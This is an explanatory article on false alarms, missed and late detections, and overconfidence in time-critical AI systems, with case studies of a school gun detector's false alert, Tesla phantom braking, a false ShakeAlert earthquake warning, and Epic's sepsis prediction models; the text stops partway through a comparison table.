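# False Alarms, Missed Events and Overconfidence in Time-Critical AI Systems

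## What makes an AI system time-critical, and how it can err

An AI system is time-critical if its output loses most or all of its value after a deadline set by outside events. An automatic emergency brake has to act before the car reaches a pedestrian. A hospital monitor has to call a nurse before the patient's blood pressure collapses, and an earthquake warning has to reach a town before the shaking does. Some of these systems use machine learning, while others are conventional automation that follows hand-written rules. The same terms describe the errors of both.

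An AI system is time-critical when its output must arrive within a *decision window*, the time between the first usable evidence of an event and the last moment at which action still helps. The window may be under a second for a braking car and days for a hurricane, and its length limits how much checking, computing and human thought is possible. A flood forecast may run for two hours and still be time-critical, if the river will top its banks in four. A web search is not time-critical, even though it usually finishes in a fraction of a second, because nobody comes to harm if it takes three seconds.

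In a time-critical task, the evidence improves as the time left to act on it runs out. Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, calls this the information–slack dilemma and illustrates it with an invented example. A text arrives in four blocks over four seconds, the question about it arrives only at the end, and the answer is due at 4.5 seconds. A program that waits for the question before it starts counting delivers the right answer at 5.25 seconds, too late. A program that guesses the question in advance delivers at 4.50 seconds if the guess was right and at 5.50 if it was wrong. A third program indexes everything as it comes in and delivers at 4.25 seconds whatever the question, but it uses more than twice the computing time of the first. These figures are assumed, not measured, but they illustrate a real choice between starting early on thin evidence, spending computing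 time on preparation that may go unused, and waiting at the risk of being late.

### Hard, firm and soft deadlines

Real-time computing, the branch of engineering concerned with computers that must respond within fixed times, classifies deadlines by the consequences of missing them. *Scheduling Data-Intensive Workloads in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* (2025) gives the usual three classes. A result that misses a *soft* deadline keeps some value, which shrinks as the delay grows. For example, a program that responds slowly to a click is annoying but still usable. A result that misses a *firm* deadline is worthless but harmless, like a video frame that arrives when the next one has already played. A result that misses a *hard* deadline is worthless, and the delay is catastrophic. The paper's example is health monitoring, where a delayed analysis of a patient's data may be fatal.

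A deadline's class depends on what counts as the result. *RTGPU* (2025) puts multimedia streaming under soft deadlines, which suits a film as a whole because losing a few frames makes it only slightly worse. But a single frame has a firm deadline because it is useless if late. The same applies to alarms. A hospital may rate its alarm service as good on average over a year, but that doesn't help a patient whose alarm came late.

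These three classes are coarse. An older idea, the *time/utility function*, replaces them with a curve that gives the value of a result at each moment it might arrive. According to *History of the Time/Utility Function, Utility Accrual Paradigm*, E. Douglas Jensen, a computer scientist then at Honeywell, devised it in 1975 to schedule the work of a radar in Safeguard, an American anti-missile system. The military decommissioned Safeguard in 1976, before the scheduler could go into service. The idea reached the open literature a decade later, when *A Time-Driven Scheduling Model for Real-Time Operating Systems* (Jensen, Locke and Tokuda, 1985) presented it under the name "time/value functions".

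The simplest such function is a step. If *d* is the deadline and *t* the time at which the result arrives, then

U(t) = 1 if t ≤ d, and U(t) = 0 if t > d.

A curve that falls from the start means "as soon as possible". A flat curve means that time does not matter, and its height shows only how important the task is. Importance and urgency are therefore separate, and a deadline alone expresses only urgency. After the deadline, the curve may stay positive or drop below zero. It would drop below zero for an evacuation order that puts families on the road just as the fire crosses it.

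The term "hard deadline" has two meanings. *Time/Utility Functions*, Jensen's introduction to the subject, describes a drop in utility from 1 to 0 as the traditional hard deadline. Other authors would call the same deadline firm. In *A Framework for Automated Competitive Analysis of On-line Scheduling of Firm-Deadline Tasks* (2014), a job that misses its deadline "does not harm but provides zero utility". In that usage, a deadline is hard only if utility becomes negative after it. Most systems in medicine, traffic and disaster warning have hard deadlines in this stronger sense, because the harm occurs whether or not the computer has finished.

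*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a work on the theory of rational agents, defines a deadline within the utility function, as a difference between the value of acting before a certain time and the value of acting after it. A starter's pistol sets the opposite constraint, since the runner must not act before it fires. Setting a deadline means working out what an answer would still be good for at each moment, which requires knowing what people will do with it.

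*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows the step in a learned system. It simulates an inspection line on which each part reaches a diverter 400 milliseconds after a camera has seen it. If no decision has come by then, the part passes, a default action called a *fallback*. The experiment compared a small machine-learning model with a script that knew the true state of every part, and added artificial delays to both. With no added delay, the model let 11.2 percent of defective parts through and cost 0.84 more per part than the script, in the simulator's units. Once the added delay reached 400 milliseconds, every decision from both was late, so every part passed, both cost 7.52 per part, and a better model would not have lowered that cost.

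The step was also less sharp than the nominal deadline suggests. The model's typical response took 3.7 milliseconds, but when the computer ran four simulations at once, the slowest one percent took 66.7 milliseconds or more. With added delays of 340 to 370 milliseconds, which ought to have left time to spare, the model was late on 6 to 13 percent of parts. In an exploratory rerun with one simulation at a time, it was late on only 0.2 to 0.4 percent. These figures come from one simulator and one family of models, so they will not carry over to other systems. But other systems with excellent average response times very likely can also miss deadlines because of their slowest responses.

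### Five outcomes instead of four

The usual way to score a detector is with a two-by-two table of whether an event occurred and whether the system raised an alarm. The four possible outcomes are a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct silence. The table does not record when the alarm came, but dividing the hits into timely and late ones fixes this.

This invented case illustrates the five outcomes. A machine-learning monitor on a hospital ward reads each patient's pulse, blood pressure and breathing, and estimates the probability that the patient is bleeding internally. It calls the staff when that probability exceeds a set value, the *alarm threshold*. At 02:00 one patient's readings show the first usable signs of bleeding. Without treatment, the patient will go into shock at 02:45. The staff need 15 minutes to reach the bed, confirm the problem and start treatment, so the last call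 that still helps is at 02:30. The decision window is therefore 30 minutes. The table also gives the *lead time*, the time an alarm leaves to act before the harm occurs.

| Outcome | Event? | Alarm? | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely detection | Yes | Inside the window | The alarm sounds at 02:10, with a lead time of 35 minutes. Treatment starts at 02:25 and prevents the shock. |
| Late detection | Yes | After the window | The alarm sounds at 02:35, with a lead time of 10 minutes. Treatment starts at 02:50, five minutes into the shock. |
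| Miss (false negative) | Yes | None | A nurse finds the patient in shock on the 04:00 round. |
| False alarm (false positive) | No | Yes | The patient in the next bed has a fast pulse from pain. The staff spend 15 minutes ruling out a bleed. |
| Correct silence | No | None | A third patient sleeps through the night, and so does the alarm. |

An ordinary score counts the alarms at 02:10 and 02:35 equally. Suppose that the monitor raises an alarm for 90 of 100 bleeding patients, but 30 of those alarms come after the window has closed. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real events that it detects, is 90 percent, but it detects only 60 percent in time to prevent the shock. A hospital that chooses the monitor for its sensitivity alone will therefore prevent fewer cases of shock than it expects. Late detection is still better than a miss in this case, because help arrives five minutes into the shock,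 while a patient whom the monitor misses is in shock for 75 minutes. The time/utility curve therefore drops at 02:30 but does not reach its lowest value.

Whether an alarm is timely depends on how quickly staff can respond as well as on when the monitor raises it. If the ward has fewer staff at night and they need 25 minutes to respond, the window closes at 02:20. An alarm at 02:25 is then too late, though the same alarm would have saved the patient with daytime staffing. The start of the window is also uncertain, because doctors who review the records may disagree by ten minutes about when the first usable signs appeared. Any count of late detections therefore depends on a judgement about when the window opened and closed, and a fair evaluation states that judgement.

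A false alarm has no window of its own, because there is no event. It does harm elsewhere, for example by keeping a nurse busy while another patient's window is running. The share of alarms that are real events is the *positive predictive value*, and it depends heavily on the *base rate*, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system examines. The number of correct silences depends on how one divides up time. A monitor that checks every patient once a minute makes 1,440 decisions per patient per day, nearly all of them correct silences, so a monitor that never sounded an alarm would have almost the same accuracy.

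Some systems rate how urgent a case is instead of only deciding whether to sound an alarm, so their errors can be larger or smaller. *Under-triage* is rating a case as less urgent than it is, and *over-triage* is rating it as more urgent.

Overconfidence is a property of the certainty that a system states or implies, so it can accompany any of the wrong outcomes in the table and has no row of its own. Suppose the ward monitor shows its probability on a screen. In the false alarm, it shows "bleeding, 98 percent", and the nurse wakes a surgeon before examining the patient. In the miss, it shows "stable, 99 percent", and the nurse skips a check that would have found the bleed. In the late detection, it shows "stable, 99 percent" until 02:34, and a nurse who thought the patient looked pale at 02:15 trusts the screen instead. A green light without a number implies much the same certainty.

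A system is overconfident when it is right less often than its stated confidence implies, so a single confident error is not enough to show overconfidence. If the monitor shows "98 percent" a hundred times and is right 98 times, its confidence is accurate despite the two bad mistakes. This match between confidence and accuracy is called *calibration*. If the monitor is right only 70 times, it is overconfident. Checking this requires a record of many statements and their outcomes, and there are several ways to measure it. When its confidence is low, a system can also decline to decide and pass the case to a person or a fallback. This is called *abstention*, and it takes time, so the window may be too short for it.

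### The urgent-computing catalogue

"Urgent computing" is now used for AI that works under such deadlines, but it originally meant only priority access to supercomputers in an emergency. Scientists normally submit supercomputer jobs and wait in a queue. In *Building an Infrastructure for Urgent Computing*, Beckman, Beschastnikh and colleagues pointed out that decisions about life-threatening situations cannot wait, and gave the example of predicting where the wind will carry poison from a ruptured railcar. Their system, SPRUCE, supported urgent jobs on supercomputers and on linked networks of computers. In a demonstration described in *New computer software enables rapid response to time-critical emergencies* (2006), scientists asked for immediate access to analyse a hypothetical, fast-changing weather emergency. Late forecasts of storms, floods, wildfires and influenza "can be useless",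 as Beckman put it in *SPRUCE* (2008). These programs were simulations, not learned models. Their users worried about delays in the queue, which priority access let them skip.

*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system time-critical when it senses, decides and often acts by itself under a strict time limit, with its parts spread over sensors, nearby computers and distant data centres. The paper lists ten "side effects" of failure in such systems. Three are false positives, false negatives and missed deadlines, the last of which it pairs with controllers that swing back and forth on delayed or conflicting commands. A fourth is the overconfident decision. Two more are unsafe physical actions, such as closing the wrong valve, and breaches of safety rules or policy by AI agents under time pressure.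 Another two involve the people in charge, who may get no usable explanation from the system, or may trust it when it is wrong and overrule it when it is right. The last two are failures that spread from one system to others, and failures that strike many places at once because all of them run the same model.

The list is useful as a checklist, and it suggests one cause of overconfidence. To meet a deadline, engineers often shrink a model so that it runs quickly on a small computer near the sensor. Chigullapally and colleagues argue that shrinking tends to damage calibration, so that the model gives confident wrong answers, which discourage people from stepping in when they are most needed. If so, making a model faster can also make it overconfident. But they report no measurements of this or of any other item on the list. They rely on citations and short invented examples: bad wind readings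 that send fire crews to the wrong place, a flood model that meets rainfall unlike any in its training data, and false traffic reports during an evacuation. These examples illustrate weaknesses and attacks rather than the ten side effects, which get only a sentence or two each.

The same goes for their claim that false negatives are "more dangerous than false positives". On the invented ward, this is plainly true of a single error, because losing fifteen minutes of a nurse's time matters far less than losing a life. It is much less clear when the response is itself dangerous, as with hard braking on a motorway or evacuating an intensive-care unit. The claim also leaves open how many false alarms are acceptable for each miss avoided. Chigullapally and colleagues also describe the result of a false negative as a "delayed or absent" response, which groups late detections with misses, although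 the two can need different fixes. A lower alarm threshold or a better model may catch an event that the system would have missed, but when a correct alarm is late because the computer was slow, as on the simulated inspection line, the system needs a faster computer.

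## False alarms and the arithmetic of rare events

On the hypothetical ward, a false alarm took up 15 minutes of staff time. Whether a hospital can spare that time depends on how many false alarms there are for each real one. When the event is rare, there are many, even if the detector is very accurate.

Three numbers determine the positive predictive value: the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *s*, and the *false-positive rate* *f*, which is the share of non-events that set off an alarm. Take *N* cases. *Nb* of them are events, and the system raises an alarm for *Nbs* of these. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are non-events, and the system raises an alarm for *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of these. Divide the real alarms by all the alarms, and *N* drops out:

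positive predictive value = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

This is a form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

Suppose a gun detector examines short clips from school cameras, and one clip in a million shows a gun. The detector catches 99 percent of the guns and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of the harmless clips, or one in 10,000. In a million clips, it will almost certainly flag the gun, along with about 100 harmless clips. Only about one alarm in a hundred is real, although the detector classifies 99.99 percent of all clips correctly. An alarm is still strong evidence, since it raises the chance of a gun nearly ten thousand times, from one in a million to about one in a hundred.

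| Detector | Real alarms per million clips | False alarms per million clips | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| Sensitivity raised to 100% | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| False-positive rate cut to 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| False-positive rate cut to 1 in a million | 0.99 | 1 | 50% |
| Guns ten times as common | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |

When events are rare, a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate raises the share of alarms that are real far more than perfect sensitivity would. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computers for break-ins. He imagined a small office whose machines write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two attempted intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000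 would leave a third of its alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate limits how well such a system can perform, and he doubted that detectors could reach one in 100,000 and still catch half of the intrusions. He acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the formula gives similar results for any equally rare event.

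The false-positive rate, like the number of correct silences, depends on how one divides up time. If an engineer cuts the same footage into clips a tenth as long and the detector raises the same false alarms, the rate falls about tenfold, but the people who receive the alarms notice no difference. The number of false alarms per day, or per real event, is harder to lower artificially.

### A crisp packet at Kenwood High School

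Baltimore County Public Schools bought a machine-learning gun detector from Omnilert in 2023, and Maryland's Inspector General for Education later investigated it. According to The Baltimore Banner's report on the findings, the software searches images from 9,500 cameras and has sent staff thousands of alerts, of which fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. If a real event is a threat that needs the police, the positive predictive value is below 1 percent. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* describes the other 99 percent as false positives. That goes slightly further than the finding, because an alert could correctly detect a gun, such as the pistol in a police officer's holster, without requiring a call.

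Lon Engel, a lawyer for students who sued over the system, said it produced 12 false positives a day in the county, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*. That figure is a claim by one side in a lawsuit. It works out to about one false positive a day for every 790 cameras. If the cameras run around the clock, they produce about 82 million ten-second clips a day, so roughly one clip in seven million would trigger a false alert. That rate would be far lower than the invented detector's one in 10,000, but almost none of the alerts would need the police, because guns are so rarely in view of a school camera.

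On 20 October 2025, one of the false alerts brought armed officers to Kenwood High School. Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside with friends after football practice, holding a packet of crisps. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), and the other details from the Inspector General's findings.

| Time | The alarm | The cancellation |
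|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert. Fifteen people receive it, five in the school system and ten in the police department. | |
| 7:05–7:06 | | Two school safety officials and a police department officer review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours. | The principal has not noticed the cancellation. |
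| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". | |
| Later | Police find no weapon. | The principal notices the cancellation after police say that they have cleared the grounds. |

Officers drew their guns, and body-camera footage shows them handcuffing and searching the students. Weeks later, Allen's grandfather told the Banner that the boy was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting.

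The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the picture. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone screen could make a user overlook the text that cancelled the alert. The principal was not supposed to make the decision. Under the district's procedure, trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert, and other administrators receive it only for their awareness.

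The harm would not have occurred if the software had ignored the crisp packet, or if the cancellation had reached everyone who was acting on the alert. In the second case, the episode would have ended at 7:06, eleven minutes before the principal's call. The cancellation went out quickly enough, but only to the people who had received the original alert. As the alarm passed from the principal to the school's officer, and then to the precinct and the patrol cars, a possible gun that reviewers had ruled out became a report of a person with a weapon. Nobody along that chain had to check whether the alert was still active.

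A simple remedy would be to wait until the reviewers have finished before sending notices meant only for awareness. At Kenwood, this would have delayed those notices by about two minutes, and the people receiving them had no part in the decision. The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, move staff from text messages to Omnilert's app, and hold training twice a year. WMAR-2 News also reports the finding that the district loses control over an alert once the police are involved.

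Accounts differ on what caused the false alert. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the packet and other image problems. The Inspector General's report attributes the alert to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand, and says the software showed no racial bias. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. The cause matters for prevention, since a fix for shiny packaging will not help if a hand near a hip triggered the alert. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) argues for analysing false positives as thoroughly as true ones, and this disagreement is a good reason to do so.

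On 17 November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board, the principal and others. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026) gives the fullest account of the complaint, whose allegations no court has yet ruled on. The complaint says that the alert carried a confidence rating of 90 percent, that Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the image and approved it, and that at least six police cars came. If such ratings are typical, they cannot be the probability that a gun is present, because so few alerts need the police. The complaint also says that the principal overrode the cancellation, but the Inspector General found that she had not seen it. It further alleges that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. If that is true, the officers could still have stopped the response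 themselves.

Eighteen days after Kenwood, on 7 November 2025, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1267* records that staff kept students in a supervised area while officers searched the school and found no weapon. The district had held a safety meeting for staff two days earlier.

### Braking for nothing, and an earthquake that did not happen

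Other false alarms do much less damage, largely because of how people respond to them. From late 2021, American drivers complained that their Teslas braked hard on open roads while driver-assistance software, which uses machine learning to interpret camera images, was controlling their speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation covering 695,000 cars in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's closing document, *ODI Resume* (2026), counts 25,900 reports after removing duplicates. Typically, a car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within one to three seconds, often in sunshine with shadows on the road and no vehicle ahead. Some of Tesla's data were consistent with a link to the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

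NHTSA identified no collisions. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The agency cited "a low demonstrated hazard" and closed the case without requiring Tesla to act, but it added that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists. The reports cannot give a false-positive rate because they are complaints, which rose with a recall and press coverage, and nobody has compared them with the distance driven. They also do not show that false braking is generally safe. It is dangerous if the car behind is too close, and in these cases the car slowed little enough, or the driver reacted quickly enough, to keep a gap.

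A driver who feels a false braking can cancel it within a second or two, but a public earthquake warning cannot wait even that long. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, is conventional automation that detects the first waves at seismic stations, estimates the size of the earthquake and sends warnings to phones before the stronger shaking arrives. Shortly after 8 a.m. on 4 December 2025, it announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. According to the system's own summary (ShakeAlert, 2025), people in Carson City would have had about seven seconds before the shaking, and people in Reno about twelve. People hundreds of miles away received phone alerts with instructions to drop and hold on to something sturdy, according to *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (Graff, 2025).

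This was ShakeAlert's first false alarm in more than 170 alerts since 2019, The Washington Times (2025) reported, so its positive predictive value is above 99 percent even though large earthquakes are rare. One safeguard is agreement among stations, which can make the false-positive rate very low. Suppose that each of five stations sends a false signal in one out of every thousand ten-second intervals. If the stations fail independently, all five will send a false signal in the same interval about once in 300 million years.

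On 4 December the stations did not fail independently. According to USGS's preliminary explanation, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), three of the five stations gave false readings because of a shared communications fault between Reno and the data centres. A fourth had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth picked up city noise, which is common. In the invented example, three stations with a shared fault count as one, and the expected wait drops from 300 million years to about 300 years. USGS says that its software safeguards "proved insufficient" and that it is changing them while keeping detection extremely fast. It could not have added a human reviewer, because seven seconds of warning leaves too little time for one.

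Reports differ on when the alert was cancelled. Fang (2025), in *USGS says alerts for magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada*, puts the cancellation several minutes after the alert, while FOX Weather's *USGS says Nevada magnitude 5.9 earthquake didn't happen* puts it at roughly an hour. The difference hardly mattered to people under their desks, because the lack of shaking had shown within a minute that the alert was false. It mattered more to officials deciding whether to send out crews. The lawmakers' letter in the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry* (2025) describes confusion among emergency managers as well as the public.

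### Is a false alarm merely inconvenient?

A hundred false alarms for each real gun is acceptable if a false alarm is only an inconvenience. Most of the alerts in Baltimore County probably are only that. If there are 12 a day and each occupies three people for two minutes, as at Kenwood, the district spends 72 minutes of staff time a day on them. But averages don't show the few alerts that escalate, and these can do harm in several ways.

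Responding to a false alarm can injure or frighten people, as it did at Kenwood. It also ties up responders, as on the invented ward. While officers searched Parkville High School, someone with a real emergency elsewhere in the county may have waited longer for help. This harm is hard to see because the people it affects never hear of the alert. Repeated false alarms also erode responders' trust in later alerts.

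The worst false alarms lead to an action that nobody can reverse. A driver can speed up again after a needless slowdown and a person can get up from under a desk, but a police officer cannot take back a shot. Nobody fired at Kenwood, but according to the complaint, one officer told the students, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". If he was right, the outcome depended partly on how four frightened teenagers behaved. A false alarm does little harm when people can reverse the response in time, so a system that sends armed officers needs more checking before they leave than one that tells people to take cover.

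Omnilert and the school district replied that the detector had worked as designed. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the company says the system detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. The superintendent agreed that the program "did what it was supposed to do", since its job is to alert staff, who then verify. The arithmetic supports part of this reply. Suppose reviewers of the invented detector's alarms approve 99 percent of the real ones and only 1 percent of the false ones. About half of the alarms they pass on will then be real, up from one in a hundred. With a base rate this low, a second check that can tell guns from crisp packets is necessary. At Kenwood, the district's reviewers got the answer right within two minutes.

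The reply covers only the part of the system that worked. The company said that its involvement ended when staff marked the event as resolved, but the harm came afterwards, through a notification the same system had sent to people outside the review. One human check had already failed, since by the company's account its personnel had verified the image before forwarding it. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* points out that Omnilert has advertised its software as able to tell guns from phones and hand tools and so "diminish false positives", which is hard to reconcile with the view that false positives are simply the reviewers' responsibility. In its statement on the lawsuit, the company said that it sends anything that could be a firearm for review because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. It also said that "a canceled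 alert must stay canceled", which at Kenwood depended on the principal noticing a text message.

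## Missed and late detections

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing a 16-year-old girl and then himself. The school's Omnilert gun-detection software raised no alarm. Missing a real gun is the error the company most wants to avoid. The school district said afterwards that no camera had a close enough view of the gun for the software to recognise it.

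If the cameras had no clear view of the gun, a better model would have made no difference because it would have received the same images. A camera in another place might have helped. If the gun had been in plain view and the software had mistaken it for a phone, the failure would have looked the same to the people in the cafeteria, but the model would have needed improvement and new cameras would have wasted money.

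### Four causes of silence

On the hypothetical ward, a patient shows the first usable signs of bleeding at 02:00. The monitor can fail to bring help for four reasons, each with its own remedy.

| Cause | On the ward | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence never reaches the model | The blood-pressure cuff has slipped off, and the last reading on file is from midnight. | A sensor that reports when it has lost contact |
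| The model scores the evidence too low | It receives a fast pulse and a falling blood pressure, but puts the probability of bleeding at 4 percent. | A better model or a lower alarm threshold |
| A filter or tracker discards the evidence | The score crosses the threshold, but the software has muted the bed for eight hours after a false alarm at midnight. | A mute that ends if the readings get worse |
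| People already know | The alarm sounds at 02:20, ten minutes after a nurse noticed how pale the patient was and called a surgeon. | Evidence that does not depend on what the staff have noticed |

In the last row, the monitor does sound an alarm within the decision window. The usual table of outcomes, and most scores that penalise lateness, would count this as a timely detection. But the surgeon was already on the way, so the alarm changed nothing. A system can score well for years this way without giving anyone new information.

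### Why misses are hard to count

Missed detections are harder to count than false alarms, which leave a record and usually a witness. Baltimore County can count its gun alerts because staff review each one. To count the guns its cameras missed, someone would have to watch all the footage, and would still not see a gun that stayed inside a jacket. Most misses are discovered only when harm follows, as at Antioch, so the known misses largely exclude those that caused no harm.

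Hospitals can search their records afterwards for missed cases, but they first have to decide what counts as a case. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, has several standard definitions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits and found 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. The number of missed cases therefore changes with the definition, even if the model's alarms stay the same.

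The way a study defines an event can also hide the worst misses. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a body fluid culture and given antibiotics. They acknowledge that this leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. If the model gives no alert and doctors also miss the infection, the patient is counted as not having sepsis and the lack of an alert is counted as correct.

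When an event is rare, a model can miss most cases and still be right about nearly everyone it doesn't flag. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a test on 166,943 visits by children to emergency departments in New York, of which 189, or about one in 900, involved sepsis. The model caught 36 percent of those cases. The article says clinicians can be nearly certain about children without an alert, because 99 percent of them did not have sepsis. But a model that never raised an alert would be correct for 99.9 percent of visits. The researchers warned that relying on such a model could create "a false sense of security".

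### The Epic Sepsis Model

The children's model is a recent counterpart to the much better-known Epic Sepsis Model for adults, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to a large share of American hospitals. The original version of the adult model is a fairly simple statistical model that combines data from a patient's record into a risk score every 15 minutes. Each hospital sets its own alarm threshold. The timing of an alert matters because, according to research that Dutta and colleagues cite, each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality.

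Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when a University of Michigan team published an outside test of it in 2021. The team compared the model's scores for 38,455 stays at the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019 with signs and diagnoses of sepsis in the records. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. With an alert at a score of 6 or more, the model detected 843 of these and missed 1,709, a sensitivity of 33 percent. In all, it would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18 percent), and about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

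Most of the 843 patients the alert caught were already getting care, and only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. Staff would have had to examine 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

Epic disputed the findings, objecting that the approach was hypothetical and that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A member of the Michigan team replied that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are a poor guide to when the illness began (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The figures are old and describe one hospital system in 2018 and 2019, but more than 100 organisations were still running the original version of the model in August 2025, according to an Epic count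 cited by Wong and colleagues.

The 2021 test did not show how well the model could predict sepsis before doctors recognised it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using roughly 77,000 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. With only the scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the AUROC was 0.62, close to the 0.63 in the 2021 test. But some of those scores came after doctors had recognised the illness. Excluding those scores lowered the AUROC to 0.47, which is no better than chance.

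The model's score probably reflected the doctors' own suspicions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, the orders go into the record, and the score goes up. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024) that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion". The original model used antibiotics as an input. An alert that follows an antibiotic order may be correct, but it goes to the person who placed the order and already suspected sepsis.

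An AUROC of 0.62 describes how well the model's scores rank patients. It does not mean that the model finds 62 percent of patients with sepsis, though news reports often put it in similar terms. Becker's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, for example, gives an "accuracy" of 62 percent, which falls to 53 percent for predictions from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. How many patients the model finds depends on where a hospital sets the threshold.

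### Did the fault lie in the hospital's data?

Santoro (2026) explains the 2021 result differently in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?* He argues that the breakdown happened "upstream of the model", because staff had entered laboratory values and vital signs late, or in fields that the model could not read. A doctor working from the same record, he argues, would have had the same bad information. He gives no figures for how many entries were late or missing.

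The comparison with a doctor doesn't fit the evidence well. Doctors at Michigan gave timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients the model flagged, and in the later study the model did no better than chance until doctors had acted. Santoro is still partly right, since doctors can see the patient as well as the record, and any model that reads only records will lag behind them.

Epic's sepsis model did not, on the whole, do much better at other hospitals than at Michigan, which suggests that the trouble was not just one hospital's careless record-keeping. TechTarget describes a meta-analysis in which Northwell Health researchers pooled 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, barely above Michigan's figure. Many hospitals may keep records just as carelessly, but the model's results also vary with the kinds of patients a hospital treats. University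 of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports worse performance in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once.

The most direct test is to run a different model on the same records. Epic released a second version in 2022, and Wong, who had also worked on the 2021 test, and colleagues compared it with the original at four American health systems, including Michigan. While the new version sent alerts to staff, the original kept scoring the same patients in the background. The new version did better at every site and every threshold. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At thresholds that caught 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of the new version's alerts were real, compared with 7 to 14 percent of the original's.

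The records therefore contained useful evidence that the original model failed to use. This doesn't rule out bad data in 2018, because the comparison used patients from 2023 to 2025, and each site had first tuned the new version to its own past data. But the claim that the fault lay in the data "and not the inference" is too strong. An October 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, blames the model, which it says learned clinicians' suspicions rather than physiology. This explanation fits the later tests better.

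Missing data causes misses in the new version of Epic's sepsis model. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count has come back, so Epic advises hospitals to ignore them until then. At Michigan, 30 percent of sepsis cases met the criteria during that first hour, and Wong and colleagues left them out of the analysis. Counting them as misses would lower a sensitivity of 60 percent to 42 percent. The model did not help with these patients, though many were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert.

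### The successor model

Two more teams have tested the second version, both in "silent" mode, with the scores hidden from staff so that the alerts could not influence treatment. Dutta and colleagues tested it at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, is the newest evaluation and covers 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine's three hospitals, also in the Boston area.

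| Evaluation | Version | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
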